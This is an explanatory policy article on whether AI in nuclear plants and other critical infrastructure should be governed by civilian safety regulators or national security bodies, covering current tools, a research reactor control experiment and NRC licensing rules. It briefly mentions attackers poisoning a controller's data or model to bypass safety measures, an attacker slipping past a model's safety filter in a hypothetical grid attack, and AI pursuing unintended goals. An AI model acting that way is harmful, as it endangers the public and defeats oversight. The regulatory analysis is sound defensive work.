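# Regulating AI in nuclear power and other critical infrastructure under national security

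## AI in power plants and grids: what it does and who oversees it

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm a country's safety, economy or security, such as power stations and grids, water works, transport and communications. Public bodies oversee it sector by sector. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves binding reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is the NRC's counterpart in Britain. Operators in these sectors now use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly to search documents and to catch failing equipment early, and in July 2026 researchers announced that an AI model had adjusted the power of a working research reactor. Governments have not settled whether the rules for such systems should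 come from existing civilian regulators, a general AI law, voluntary standards, or national security bodies and powers.

### The control network of a plant

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, unlike office information technology (IT), where a fault can lose a company's records. A fault in OT can have physical effects, such as opening a valve.

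Engineers commonly describe the networks of an industrial site with the Purdue model, which arranges them in levels from 0, the machinery, to 5, the corporate network. In a water pumping station, for example, level 0 includes the pump motor and a sensor that measures the pressure in the pipe. At level 1, a small rugged computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC) reads the sensor and adjusts the motor's speed to hold the pressure at a set value. At level 2, an operator watches the pump on a screen and can change that value. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes a database, called a historian, that stores years of sensor readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where staff order parts, file reports and read email.

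AI could be used at every level. The examples below come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other security agencies.

| Purdue level | What is there | Example of an AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, motors, valves | Readings from the devices serve as training data for predictive models |
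| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | A small pre-trained model inside the controller balances load or keeps the process in a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operators' screens and the software behind them | A model picks up early signs of an equipment fault and alerts the operator |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, production management | A model predicts when a part will need maintenance |
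| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT | A language model speeds up paperwork; other models search OT and IT data for intruders |

At levels 0 to 3, engineers mostly use predictive models, which learn from past readings what normal operation looks like. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language, typically run at levels 4 and 5, sometimes using data the company has copied from the OT network.

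The border between level 3 and level 4 matters most for security. Nuclear plants isolate the reactor's control network from the office network, a separation engineers call an air gap. In 2019 malware got into the administrative network of India's Kudankulam plant, but the isolation kept it out of the reactor's controls, according to a June 2026 NDTV report. Isolation can still fail, as when the Stuxnet malware reached isolated systems in Iran's uranium enrichment programme and disrupted the physical process.

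### Advice and control

Advisory AI informs or recommends, while a person decides and acts. An AI controller's output changes the state of equipment, whether or not a person approves each step. Suppose a model at the pumping station calculates that the pump is running too fast. The model is advisory if it puts a message on the operator's screen and she turns the speed down herself. It is a controller if it sends the new speed to the PLC, whether or not the operator must first click "approve".

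Plants have relied on automation for decades. Conventional programmable logic controllers (PLCs) run logic that one engineer wrote and another can read, whereas machine-learning models rely on patterns learned from data. The risks CISA lists for using these models in operational technology (OT) include the difficulty of explaining their decisions and drift, the loss of accuracy that occurs when a plant changes and its data no longer resemble the training data.

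AI that only advises operators can also cause harm. According to CISA, operators who rely on it can miss a warning because the AI missed it, and over time they can lose the skill of running the equipment by hand.

### What US reactors use now

Nearly all of the 94 US nuclear reactors were offered advisory AI tools in 2026 and most accepted, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article from that autumn, which Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes at length. Much of the appeal is help with paperwork. A plant has to document its compliance with regulations and its response to every problem, down to a crack in the pavement, and its skilled workforce is shrinking.

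The most widely available tool is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which the Californian company Atomic Canyon built with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the Nuclear Energy Institute and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. After six months of pilots, the company opened it in August 2026 to every North American plant that belongs to these industry bodies. Staff ask questions in plain language and get answers that cite the source records. A companion tool searches the industry's shared reports of past faults, known as "operating experience", by meaning as well as keyword. Atomic Canyon trained its models on public NRC documents, and NIVA adds private industry material such as operating records and corrective procedures, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026).

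NIVA will do more than search. Atomic Canyon (2026) has announced that it will pilot a troubleshooting tool later in the year to guide users through technical questions. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, a talk by EPRI's Austin (2026) at the NRC's AI symposium, lists decision support among the project's objectives. Both uses are still advisory, but advice about a fault in progress matters more than retrieving an old report.

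Sorting defect reports is another established use of AI. Plant staff log every problem in a condition report, from broken office chairs to leaking pipes, and experienced staff then spend tens of hours judging which ones matter. Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* put the cost of this process at hundreds of millions of dollars a year and described software from Idaho National Laboratory, a US Energy Department nuclear research laboratory, that reads and sorts the reports automatically. The American Nuclear Society's *Power & Operations* reported in December 2025 that employees at Southern Nuclear, an operator in the south-eastern US, had built their own AI agents (programs that can carry out a series of steps by themselves) to help with maintenance and reviews of plant performance.

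According to *IEEE Spectrum*, the language models of NIVA and a competitor, Nuclearn, which claims more than 65 US partners, "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Everything the suppliers have published agrees that the models don't control plants, but the magazine's description overlooks Nuclearn's use of live operating data. In July 2026 Nuclearn (2026) launched Equipment AI, which combines sensor readings from a plant's historian with work orders, operator logs and design documents to help engineers diagnose alarms in real time. The company reports that it is already live at several plants. By Nuclearn's account, Equipment AI sends no commands and is therefore advisory, but an engineer who wrongly dismisses an alarm on its advice has still affected operations.

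These accounts come from suppliers and operators, or from journalists who interviewed them. Suppliers and operators have equally good commercial reasons to stress how useful the tools are and how separate they are from the controls.

AI has also reached the licensing process, for both applicants and the regulator. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* reported that an Energy Department team used it to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day, work that normally takes a team four to six weeks. In *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, the NRC's chief AI officer, Flanders, lists reviews of applications to raise a reactor's power, licence renewals and preparation for inspections among the agency's uses of AI, some of which are still under development.

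### The claim about four reactors

The communications analyst Steve Saunders gave a more alarming account in a Fierce Network op-ed, *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*. He wrote that four US reactors had AI in live operation while the NRC had no regulations specific to it. Two of the reactors belong to Constellation Energy, the largest US nuclear operator, one to the Californian utility PG&E and one to Purdue University in Indiana.

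Saunders says Constellation uses AI for predictive maintenance, fuel cycle planning and monitoring temperatures inside the core. The core monitoring may be ThermalLimits.ai, which Blue Wave AI Labs developed with Constellation and Southern Nuclear. It forecasts thermal limits in boiling water reactors, according to ANS's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*. Thermal limits are the limits on how hard the fuel may run before its casing is at risk. A wrong forecast would be more serious than a bad search result, but the tool only makes forecasts and does not move control rods.

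PG&E's Diablo Canyon plant is a weaker case. Its tool, Neutron Enterprise, is another Atomic Canyon product, and it finds and summarises documents. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used at a nuclear* (2025) reported that PG&E expected the tool to cut into the roughly 15,000 hours a year that staff spend on searches, and that the company described it as explicitly not a "decision-maker". Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, said there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running his nuclear power plant "right now".

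Purdue's reactor, PUR-1, generates no electricity. The university uses it only for teaching and research, according to Purdue University's *Engineers develop faster, more accurate AI algorithm for improving nuclear reactor performance*. The study described there ran on a digital twin, a computer model that receives the reactor's live data and lets researchers experiment without touching the reactor. Even so, PUR-1 is the only one of the four reactors where AI has since done more than advise.

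Saunders's figure is now much too low if it counts AI of any kind, which most of the fleet has accepted. It is too high if it counts only AI controllers, because PUR-1 is the only documented one among his four cases. His complaint about the rules does not depend on the count. The NRC told Fierce Network that its existing regulations were sufficient and also that it had developed none for AI. Whether both statements can be right depends on the regulations themselves.

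### Experiments and plans for direct control

In January 2025 a nuclear engineer named Zhao said in ANS's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025) that the industry was not going to let AI "take control" of reactors. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes an experiment eighteen months later on PUR-1, a reactor in Indiana. The team linked the reactor to supercomputers in Idaho and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. Software calculated how far an auxiliary control rod should move and sent the instruction across the country, which smoothed out small fluctuations in power. Nobody on site moved the rod by hand. The team first used conventional automatic control, then added a reinforcement learning model, a kind of AI that learns by trial and reward, inside a simulation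 of the reactor's physics.

This was an AI controller by the definition above, but it was tightly restricted and ran on a low-power reactor whose own safety systems could override it at any moment. The laboratory's announcement doesn't report how long the model ran or how far the power strayed, so the experiment shows that such control is possible but little about how reliable it is. The experiment also connected a reactor to a commercial cloud, which is the kind of link an air gap is meant to prevent. The partners had demonstrated secure communications with the reactor in 2025.

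Chatzidakis (2026), the associate director of PUR-1, describes a related project that aims to validate "semi-autonomous control" by experiment, using models that learn from both physics simulations and the reactor's live data. Idaho National Laboratory and the chip maker Nvidia are working on PROMETHEUS, which POWER (2026) describes as the first demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI.

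The most sweeping proposal is ADANES, the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System, which researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. ADANES is a type of nuclear plant in which a particle accelerator feeds neutrons to a core that cannot sustain a chain reaction alone. AI is only one part of the scheme, although Zaremba (2026), in *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?*, treats ADANES as an AI system for reactors. *China Daily*, which Zaremba quotes, lists five layers in the scheme: a shared data infrastructure, "world models" built on physics, control of the physical system, coordination among AI agents, and "continuous evolution".

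The control layer would be a full AI controller, and "continuous evolution" suggests that its software would keep changing after a regulator had approved it. For now ADANES is a plan, and China is still developing the engineering platform to verify it. Zaremba's account does not describe AI running any Chinese reactor today.

### What a rule can bind

People who argue about regulating AI in infrastructure often confuse rules for the developer's model, rules for the system an operator installs, and rules for the use of AI by attackers.

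A rule on the developer's model would govern how a company such as Atomic Canyon trains, tests and releases its software. The developer often cannot know where the model will be used. The same language model could summarise maintenance manuals in one plant and, if connected differently, send commands to a PLC in another.

The operator connects the AI to the plant or grid, and a rule on the installed system covers that connection. Such a rule can specify which data the AI may read, which equipment it may command, who approves its actions and what shuts it off. Regulators that license plants already have this kind of authority over operators, but they have much less over a software firm that sells to many industries.

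Attackers are the hardest group to regulate because they have already decided to break the law. Fuming Jiang of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, told NDTV that nuclear plants have already been hacked. NDTV also warned that AI could speed up an attacker's reconnaissance and help malware adapt. In practice, a government worried about these attacks has to regulate others, either by making AI developers withhold hacking capabilities from the public or by making operators build stronger defences. AI controllers can also be attacked. An intruder who tampers with a controller's data or model may get it to bypass a safety measure without touching the equipment directly.

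### Two kinds of regulation

National security regulation consists of binding rules that defence, intelligence, homeland security or energy security bodies set or enforce, or that officials impose under emergency or defence powers. These bodies base their standards on a threat. They can issue orders to a named company, restrict information to people with a security clearance, and often keep their evidence secret. Commercial regulation consists of rules that civilian authorities make for private firms. Its tools are licences, product rules and liability for damage. The authorities normally publish the rules, take comments on drafts and answer to the courts.

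The best-known threat-based standard in the nuclear field is the design basis threat, the official description of the attackers an operator must be able to defend against. Officials use intelligence to specify how many attackers there would be, what weapons and skills they would have, and whether an employee would help them. The operator builds defences to match, and inspectors test them. The state is responsible for dealing with attacks that exceed the description.

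Safety rules rest on different evidence from security rules. Engineers can estimate from records how often a type of pump fails. Past frequencies are a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker can study the plant and choose the worst moment, so officials rely on judgements about what an adversary could manage. They also keep the details confidential, because attackers who read them would know what force they need to exceed.

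Civil nuclear law has combined safety and national security regulation from the start. In the United States, the NRC, a civilian licensing body, sets the design basis threat for power reactors. Its mission, as Flanders quotes it, is both to "protect public health and safety" and to "advance the nation's common defense and security". Makers of office software are affected too. Nuclearn advertises its products as compliant with Part 810, the Energy Department's rules on transferring nuclear technology abroad, which exist to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

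Moving oversight of AI in reactors to national security bodies would change who decides more than it would change the methods, because the nuclear industry already has threat-based standards, background checks and confidential rules. Nearly everything would be new for a municipal water company, which has no design basis threat to meet and few if any employees with a security clearance.

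## The case for regulating it as national security

The argument advocates make for having national security bodies govern AI in infrastructure starts from attacks and catastrophes rather than everyday faults. It has five premises and a conclusion.

1. The worst outcome would cost more than a firm could pay or insure. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, write of harms that "could exceed any industry's ability to compensate".
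2. Hostile states seek that outcome. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have shown "both the capability and intent to target nuclear facilities", according to the Internet Security Alliance's *The Nuclear-Cyber Convergence*.
3. Much of the evidence about those states is secret. The alliance, an industry association, says this leaves many operators "without a complete understanding of the adversaries they face".
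4. One flaw can strike many sites at once. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a single attack on AI suppliers could spread through several industries, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026).
5. Governments cannot wait for the harm before they act. "We can't wait to act," Senator Jack Reed said in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, a 2024 announcement from his office.
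6. Therefore bodies that have threat intelligence, and the power to act in advance, should govern AI in infrastructure.

Different people hold different parts of this argument, and some reject the conclusion. Only the premises about hostile states and secret evidence (2 and 3) give a reason to prefer a security body. The premises about cost, shared flaws and waiting (1, 4 and 5) support strict regulation, which a civilian regulator could also provide.

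### Losses that no firm can cover

Liability is the usual commercial check on a dangerous product. A firm that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, and its insurer will charge more if it is careless. The check weakens once the possible damage exceeds what the firm is worth. Suppose a utility worth $5 billion could save money with an AI controller that has a small chance of causing $100 billion of damage. Its owners can lose only their $5 billion, so they have no financial reason to care about the other $95 billion.

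The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 already caps the US nuclear industry's liability for a radiological accident at the maximum insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap helps victims get money quickly but does not make the accident less severe. They compare a reactor meltdown with an AI system that has access to critical infrastructure and pursues goals its makers did not intend. They argue that in both cases lawmakers should decide who pays as soon as the risk is visible.

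They want AI developers to document how they handle risks, and they suggest that a federal body, rather than a security agency, could certify this work. They also cite a rule from nuclear law under which an operator remains liable for harm caused by a third party, such as a saboteur, if the operator's own security was inadequate. The size of the possible loss is a good reason not to leave AI controllers to the market, but an intelligence agency has no special skill in setting liability or checking documents.

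### One flaw at many sites

In engineering, a common-cause failure occurs when one flaw or event disables several supposedly independent systems together. AI makes such failures more likely if many operators buy it from the same few suppliers. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, warns that investment in AI is concentrated in a handful of companies. It cites several large cloud outages as examples of what such concentration can cause.

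Concentration makes it more likely that many reactors will have AI faults in the same year. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 94 US reactors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious AI fault in any year, since nobody has measured the real rate. The expected number of reactors affected is 94 × 0.001 = 0.094 a year, or about one every eleven years. That average is the same whether the faults are independent or a single shared flaw hits every reactor. But the shared flaw would have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of affecting all 94 at once, which is almost impossible if the faults are independent.

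| In any one year | Independent faults | One flaw shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of reactors affected | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| Chance that at least one is affected | About 9% | 0.1% |
| Chance that ten or more are affected | About 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.1% |

The tiny figure in the last row assumes that reactors fail independently. There are about 9 trillion ways to pick ten reactors out of 94, and the chance that any particular ten all fail is 10⁻³⁰. Multiplying the two gives roughly 10⁻¹⁷, and the cases with more than ten failures add almost nothing. If the reactors share a flaw, ten or more fail whenever one does, so the chance is 1 in 1,000.

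A shared flaw therefore makes failures rarer but much larger. Grid operators plan for the sudden loss of one big power station, but they would struggle to replace dozens at once. An inspector who examined one reactor at a time would find the same 1 in 1,000 risk whether or not the reactors shared a flaw, and could miss the danger of many failing together.

Even if only 1% of each reactor's risk came from a shared flaw, there would still be a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that all 94 failed together, about a trillion times the chance of ten of them failing independently in the same year. This risk exists only if the reactors use the same AI in a role where a fault can damage them. The AI tools that most of the US fleet has accepted only give advice, so for now a shared error would affect the equipment only if staff trusted it and acted on it.

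This is a strong argument for overseeing the whole fleet. A regulator could require plants to use different suppliers or to keep a conventional backup that does not depend on the model. The NRC licenses every US power reactor and could impose such rules without becoming a security agency.

But the 1 in 1,000 in the example covers only accidents. It doesn't account for an attacker who discovers the shared flaw, keeps it secret and exploits it everywhere on the coldest night of the year.

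### Private operators and state attackers

Nuclear operators spend tens of millions of dollars a year on cybersecurity, while hostile states have budgets of hundreds of millions, according to the Internet Security Alliance. Since 2009 the NRC has required operators to provide "high assurance" that their digital systems can withstand cyberattacks. The alliance accepts that such rules set a minimum standard but argues that no rule can make up the difference in resources.

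Larry Clinton, the alliance's president, argues that even a well-run utility leaves itself exposed to some hacking, just as a shop tolerates some theft when guards would cost more than the stolen goods. He says the business models that state authorities approve for utilities do not justify the cost of defending against a foreign government. The national government has more to lose than the utility, including public safety, yet both depend on the same computers. Chris Krebs, a former director of CISA, called this gap between commercial and national levels of security an "economic delta".

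Private power stations also matter to the US military, which increasingly uses AI that runs on the commercial cloud services they power. The alliance argues that an enemy could weaken the military by attacking a power station, without breaking into a military network. An ordinary utility has no reason to budget for the military's loss.

The alliance cites no source for its spending figures, and the comparison is loose because an operator defends its own plants, whereas a state spreads its budget over many targets. For example, the Russian campaign that reached the business network of Wolf Creek, a nuclear operator in Kansas, targeted more than 500 companies. Entering a business network is also very different from trying to cause a meltdown. The evidence of intent is stronger when attackers target the equipment itself or prepare to damage it. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI and National Security*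 describes China as placing malware in US infrastructure for later sabotage, and Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported a CISA warning that Iran-linked hackers were attacking operational technology in water and energy.

The alliance may be right about the threat, but it does not want a security regulator. In November 2025 it wrote in *ISA to Release Reports on Nation State Attacks on Private Industry* that no private company can withstand state attacks indefinitely, but it blamed part of the problem on "antiquated and unproven regulations". Nuclear operators already answer to the NRC, the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security on cybersecurity, and the alliance complains that the overlap diverts money into paperwork. Clinton wants the government to fill the gap because he thinks investors would abandon utilities that had to pay for national defence. The alliance's members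 would benefit from public money and fewer rules, so its proposed remedy deserves more suspicion than its description of the gap.

In *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls for enforceable minimum requirements against common cyberattacks and government measures to deter hostile states. A civilian regulator could enforce the requirements. Deterrence needs an intelligence service, diplomats and armed forces, but none of them has to license an AI controller.

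### Secret evidence

The best reason to give a security body regulatory power is that it may have evidence it cannot publish. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a foreign service has corrupted the training data of a model that runs pumping stations. If the agency explains how it knows, it may lose its source. Nobody at the water company has a security clearance, so the agency cannot tell the company why it should switch the model off. A civilian regulator that must give public reasons would find it hard to order the company to do so. A security body with regulatory powers could read the evidence and issue the order the same day.

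A civilian regulator without access to intelligence needs that access, which a stricter rule or a larger budget would not provide. A government can grant it without moving the regulator's job elsewhere. The NRC already uses intelligence when it sets the design basis threat. Governments can also pass warnings directly to operators, though the Internet Security Alliance complained in 2025 that Congress had let the main US law on sharing cyber threat information lapse. Secrecy therefore strengthens the case for a security body mainly in sectors such as water, where few of the operators' staff hold clearances.

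### Acting before the harm

Pendleton and colleagues make the practical case for acting early. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with the resulting cyber threats ever since. The authors think utilities are repeating the pattern with AI, and that the stakes are higher because a failed control system can cut off power or water. They also expect AI to replace staff gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in when it fails. Removing the AI might be too expensive by the time an accident shows the danger.

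In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a two-page framework for the US government to act in advance against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers from AI. The policy archive AGORA reproduces it as *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). It applies only to models that take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train and are either broadly capable or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

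Oversight would begin with the companies that sell or rent out large amounts of computing power. They would report big purchases and check who their customers were. A developer would notify the overseer before it started training a model, build in safeguards against the four dangers, and protect the model from theft. The developer would also need a licence to release the model, which the overseer would grant only if the safeguards were sufficient. The licence might let anyone download and modify a low-risk model but restrict a riskier one to vetted customers.

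The senators put national security first, but they did not insist on a security body. They offered Congress four options:

- a committee of several agencies, modelled on the one that screens foreign investment for security risks
- the Commerce Department, which houses both a standards institute and the bureau that controls sensitive exports
- the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories and has long experience with classified information
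- a new agency.

*King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024), from Senator King's office, includes the framework's covering letter. The letter relies on warnings from the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, CISA and others that criminals or hostile states could use advanced AI to develop weapons. "Nuclear" in the letter refers to weapons, so the framework covers a power station mainly as a possible target of AI-assisted hacking. A small model that adjusts a valve would fall far below the framework's computing threshold.

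The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risks from AI, welcomed the framework but wanted it to go further. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) argued that autonomous systems could cause a catastrophe even when well-meaning people use them. This argument applies more closely to an AI controller, which can do damage without an attacker.

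Congress did not enact the framework. Keith (2026) reported in *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* that, in December 2026, experts were still discussing how policymakers should deal with AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure. The senators' case for acting early is sound for any danger that is hard to reverse, but it also applies to civilian licensing, since the NRC does not wait for an accident to decide whether an operator may run a reactor.

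### Ortega's incident regime

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, by Ortega (2025) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes an overseer's day-to-day work in more detail. Ortega calls sectors "security-critical" if they pose extreme risks to national security. His test is whether the worst case could kill at least thousands of people in a short time. He includes civilian nuclear power, aviation, "dual-use" life sciences (research that could also help someone cause a deadly outbreak) and the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

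Nuclear power passes the test because a 1975 NRC report estimated that the worst accident could kill up to 3,000 people soon afterwards and up to 60,000 later through cancer. Chernobyl killed far fewer people in its first month, although one estimate attributes 4,000 eventual cancer deaths to it. Aviation passes because of the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed about 3,000 people, whereas the accidental collision at Tenerife in 1977 killed 583. Whether a technology belongs in the category therefore depends on the harm it could cause, especially if someone intends it. Ortega accepted that the AI available to the public in March 2025 did not yet appear to pose such a threat, but he expected that to change within a few years.

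His regime has three phases. In the preparatory phase, a developer writes a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not endanger national security. One claim might be that the model cannot help a technically able person with no hacking experience exploit software flaws. The evidence might be a trial in which such people did no better with the model than without it.

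An incident is then any event that weakens a claim in the case. If the developer finds someone using its model to plan an attack on an electrical substation, it has to report this even if the attack never happens. Ortega prefers this definition to an OECD one that covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. An AI company may not have a water engineer who can judge whether an attack on a treatment plant meets that description.

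Nuclear operators already report near misses. In 2024, an operator in Connecticut told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that a secondary containment, a barrier against the release of radiation, had been inoperable for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the core would melt.

Ortega acknowledges that the definition has a weakness, since a developer that claims very little will have very little to report. He suggests that the government agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as a claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

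In the rapid response phase, the developer notifies the agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency then coordinates any emergency measures, such as helping grid companies restore power. The NRC's deadlines range from one to 24 hours, depending on how serious the event is.

In the last phase, "hardening defenses", the agency investigates the cause and can demand documents and access to the model, including some of its internal workings. It can then order every relevant developer, even those that had no incident, to correct the weakness. Ortega's precedents include the fire safety rules the NRC issued in 1980 after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant, and the inspectors it stationed at every plant after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

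Ortega illustrates the regime with an imaginary attack on the grid. A developer discovers that someone has used its model to write convincing fraudulent emails to grid employees. Six hours later it calls the agency, which warns the grid company and gives the police the attacker's details. After 20 days the agency starts to investigate and finds that the attacker used a new trick to get past the model's safety filter. The agency orders developers to test their models against that trick and to cover fraudulent emails in their national security cases.

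The argument from nuclear power to AI is open to challenge. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, and provokes much more disagreement about its risks than nuclear technology does. Hatz defends the analogy as a source of concepts and warnings, which she says requires less similarity between the two technologies than copying a policy would. Ortega, however, wants to copy nuclear policies. Even if AI could kill as many people as a nuclear disaster in the worst case, those policies might not work for it, because a reactor stays in one place under one licence, while copies of a model can run anywhere. The analogy is unnecessary for AI used inside a nuclear plant, since the plant is already subject to nuclear rules.

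Ortega's regime would help most against attackers who misuse frontier models. It would not cover a small predictive model that drifts and opens the wrong valve, or the operator that connected it. He also does not say which agency should be in charge. The US agencies he takes as templates, such as the NRC, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Institutes of Health, are civilian. In nuclear power, the NRC already receives urgent reports, investigates the causes and changes the rules for every plant.

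## The case for leaving it to safety regulators

Supporters of civilian oversight argue that the body that licenses a plant should also license the AI in it. The danger posed by an AI controller depends on the equipment it controls. Running a pump 10% faster may be harmless in one cooling circuit and burst a pipe in another. The safety regulator has the plant's drawings, accident analyses and fault records, and its inspectors work on the site. An intelligence agency would have to learn all this or borrow the regulator's engineers.

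The regulator can also refuse a licence, so a nuclear operator has to show that its plant is safe before running it, whereas a government usually has to show that an ordinary product is dangerous before banning it. The operator would have the same burden of proof if a machine-learning model controlled the plant's pumps.

The NRC already takes this approach. It evaluates AI tools where companies use them in licensed activities, rather than regulating AI "as a standalone technology." It told Fierce Network that its rules were sufficient and that it had written none for AI. Those answers are compatible because a rule that covers every significant change to a reactor's controls also covers changes that involve AI, even if it doesn't mention AI.

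### How US rules would catch an AI controller

Suppose a utility wants an AI model to control the flow of feedwater, the water that a reactor's heat turns into steam. The utility would begin with section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59), which covers changes to a plant. The section relies on the plant's final safety analysis report, in which the operator describes the plant and shows how it would withstand a list of possible accidents. The government's online edition of its regulations gives the procedure in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*:

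1. The operator decides whether the new controller counts as a change. It does if it affects a function that the plant's design depends on, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or the analysis showing that the function will work. Replacing the feedwater controller would count. Installing a document search tool such as NIVA normally would not.
2. The operator checks the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence. If the new controller requires different limits, the operator needs a licence amendment from the NRC.
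3. The operator applies eight tests. It needs an amendment if the change would do any of the following:
   - make an accident in the safety report more than minimally more frequent, or its consequences more than minimally worse
   - make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely, or its consequences more than minimally worse
   - create the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a result that the report does not cover
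   - exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material
   - depart from the methods of analysis used in the report.
4. If the change passes every test, the operator may install the controller without asking the NRC. It must write down its reasons, keep the record until the licence ends, and send the NRC a summary within 24 months.
5. If the change fails any test, the operator must apply for an amendment and wait. The NRC judges the application by the considerations that govern a first licence, according to eCFR's *Issuance of amendment*, and it can say no.

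The outcome for the feedwater controller would depend on how the utility connected it. The utility could argue that the worst the model can do is send too much water or too little, and that the safety report already covers both. The malfunction would then have no new result, however strange its cause inside the model. If the same software also ran the turbine, one fault could upset both systems at once, and the report may not cover that combination. The tests therefore catch a common-cause failure inside one plant, as long as the operator's engineers think of it.

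That condition is the weak point of section 50.59. The operator reviews its own project first, and if it wrongly concludes that the change passes, the NRC might not receive even a summary for two years. Inspectors can examine the operator's written reasons sooner, but the controller may already be running by then.

Software that keeps learning would fit the procedure badly, because the operator would have to review each retraining that altered how the model controlled the feedwater. A utility could retrain its model once a year under these rules, but the "continuous evolution" that Chinese researchers propose for ADANES would be very hard to license in the United States unless the NRC approved in advance the limits within which the software could change.

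Section 50.54 also bars a company from letting anyone without an operator's licence handle a reactor's controls, with a few exceptions such as trainees. The eCFR defines "controls" as equipment that directly affects the reactor's power or its reactivity (a measure of whether the chain reaction is growing, steady or dying away). Only individuals can obtain an operator's licence, so an AI model cannot hold one. But reactors already have automatic systems that shut them down without a human command, and nobody treats those systems as unlicensed operators. The utility could argue that its AI is likewise equipment supervised by licensed people. The section does not settle how much the AI could do before that argument failed.

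*Navigating Nuclear* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, reports that section 50.54 does not allow load following, in which a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside signals, such as a grid operator's request for less power. A grid company therefore could not have its AI directly turn an existing US power reactor up and down, which would be an attractive use of AI, even if the AI were extremely reliable.

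The cybersecurity rule, section 73.54, treats an AI controller as a computer that someone might attack. Operators must protect the computers that serve safety, security and emergency functions, along with supporting systems that could compromise them. NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010) says this protection must withstand attacks up to the design basis threat. If the feedwater model fell within the rule and ran on a commercial cloud service, the utility would have to protect both the model and its connection to the cloud.

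In 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, petitioned the NRC to narrow the list of protected systems. The NRC took seven years to answer, but it refused (Federal Register, 2021). The refusal is evidence that a civilian regulator can maintain a security rule against the wishes of the industry it licenses.

### What Part 53 allows

These rules suit the reactors that run today. Developers of new reactors can instead choose Part 53, which is much more permissive about automation. The NRC (2026) announced Part 53 on 25 March 2026 as its first new reactor licensing framework in decades. It took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

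Licensed people must still handle the controls, but at some plants they do not need individual licences from the NRC. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* explains that Part 53 creates a category of "self-reliant-mitigation" plants, whose designs meet the safety criteria without relying on human action to limit an accident. At these plants, a general licence covers any employee whose job may involve the controls and who follows its restrictions, under eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators*. NRC's *Part 53* also lists smaller staffs and remote operation among the new framework's features.

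Part 53 also permits load following. Under eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, a licensed operator, an automatic protection system with extra-cautious settings, or "an automated control system" must be able to immediately refuse any outside demand that could threaten safe operation. Load following is exempt from the usual requirement that a licensed person monitor the plant while someone uses other equipment that affects its power.

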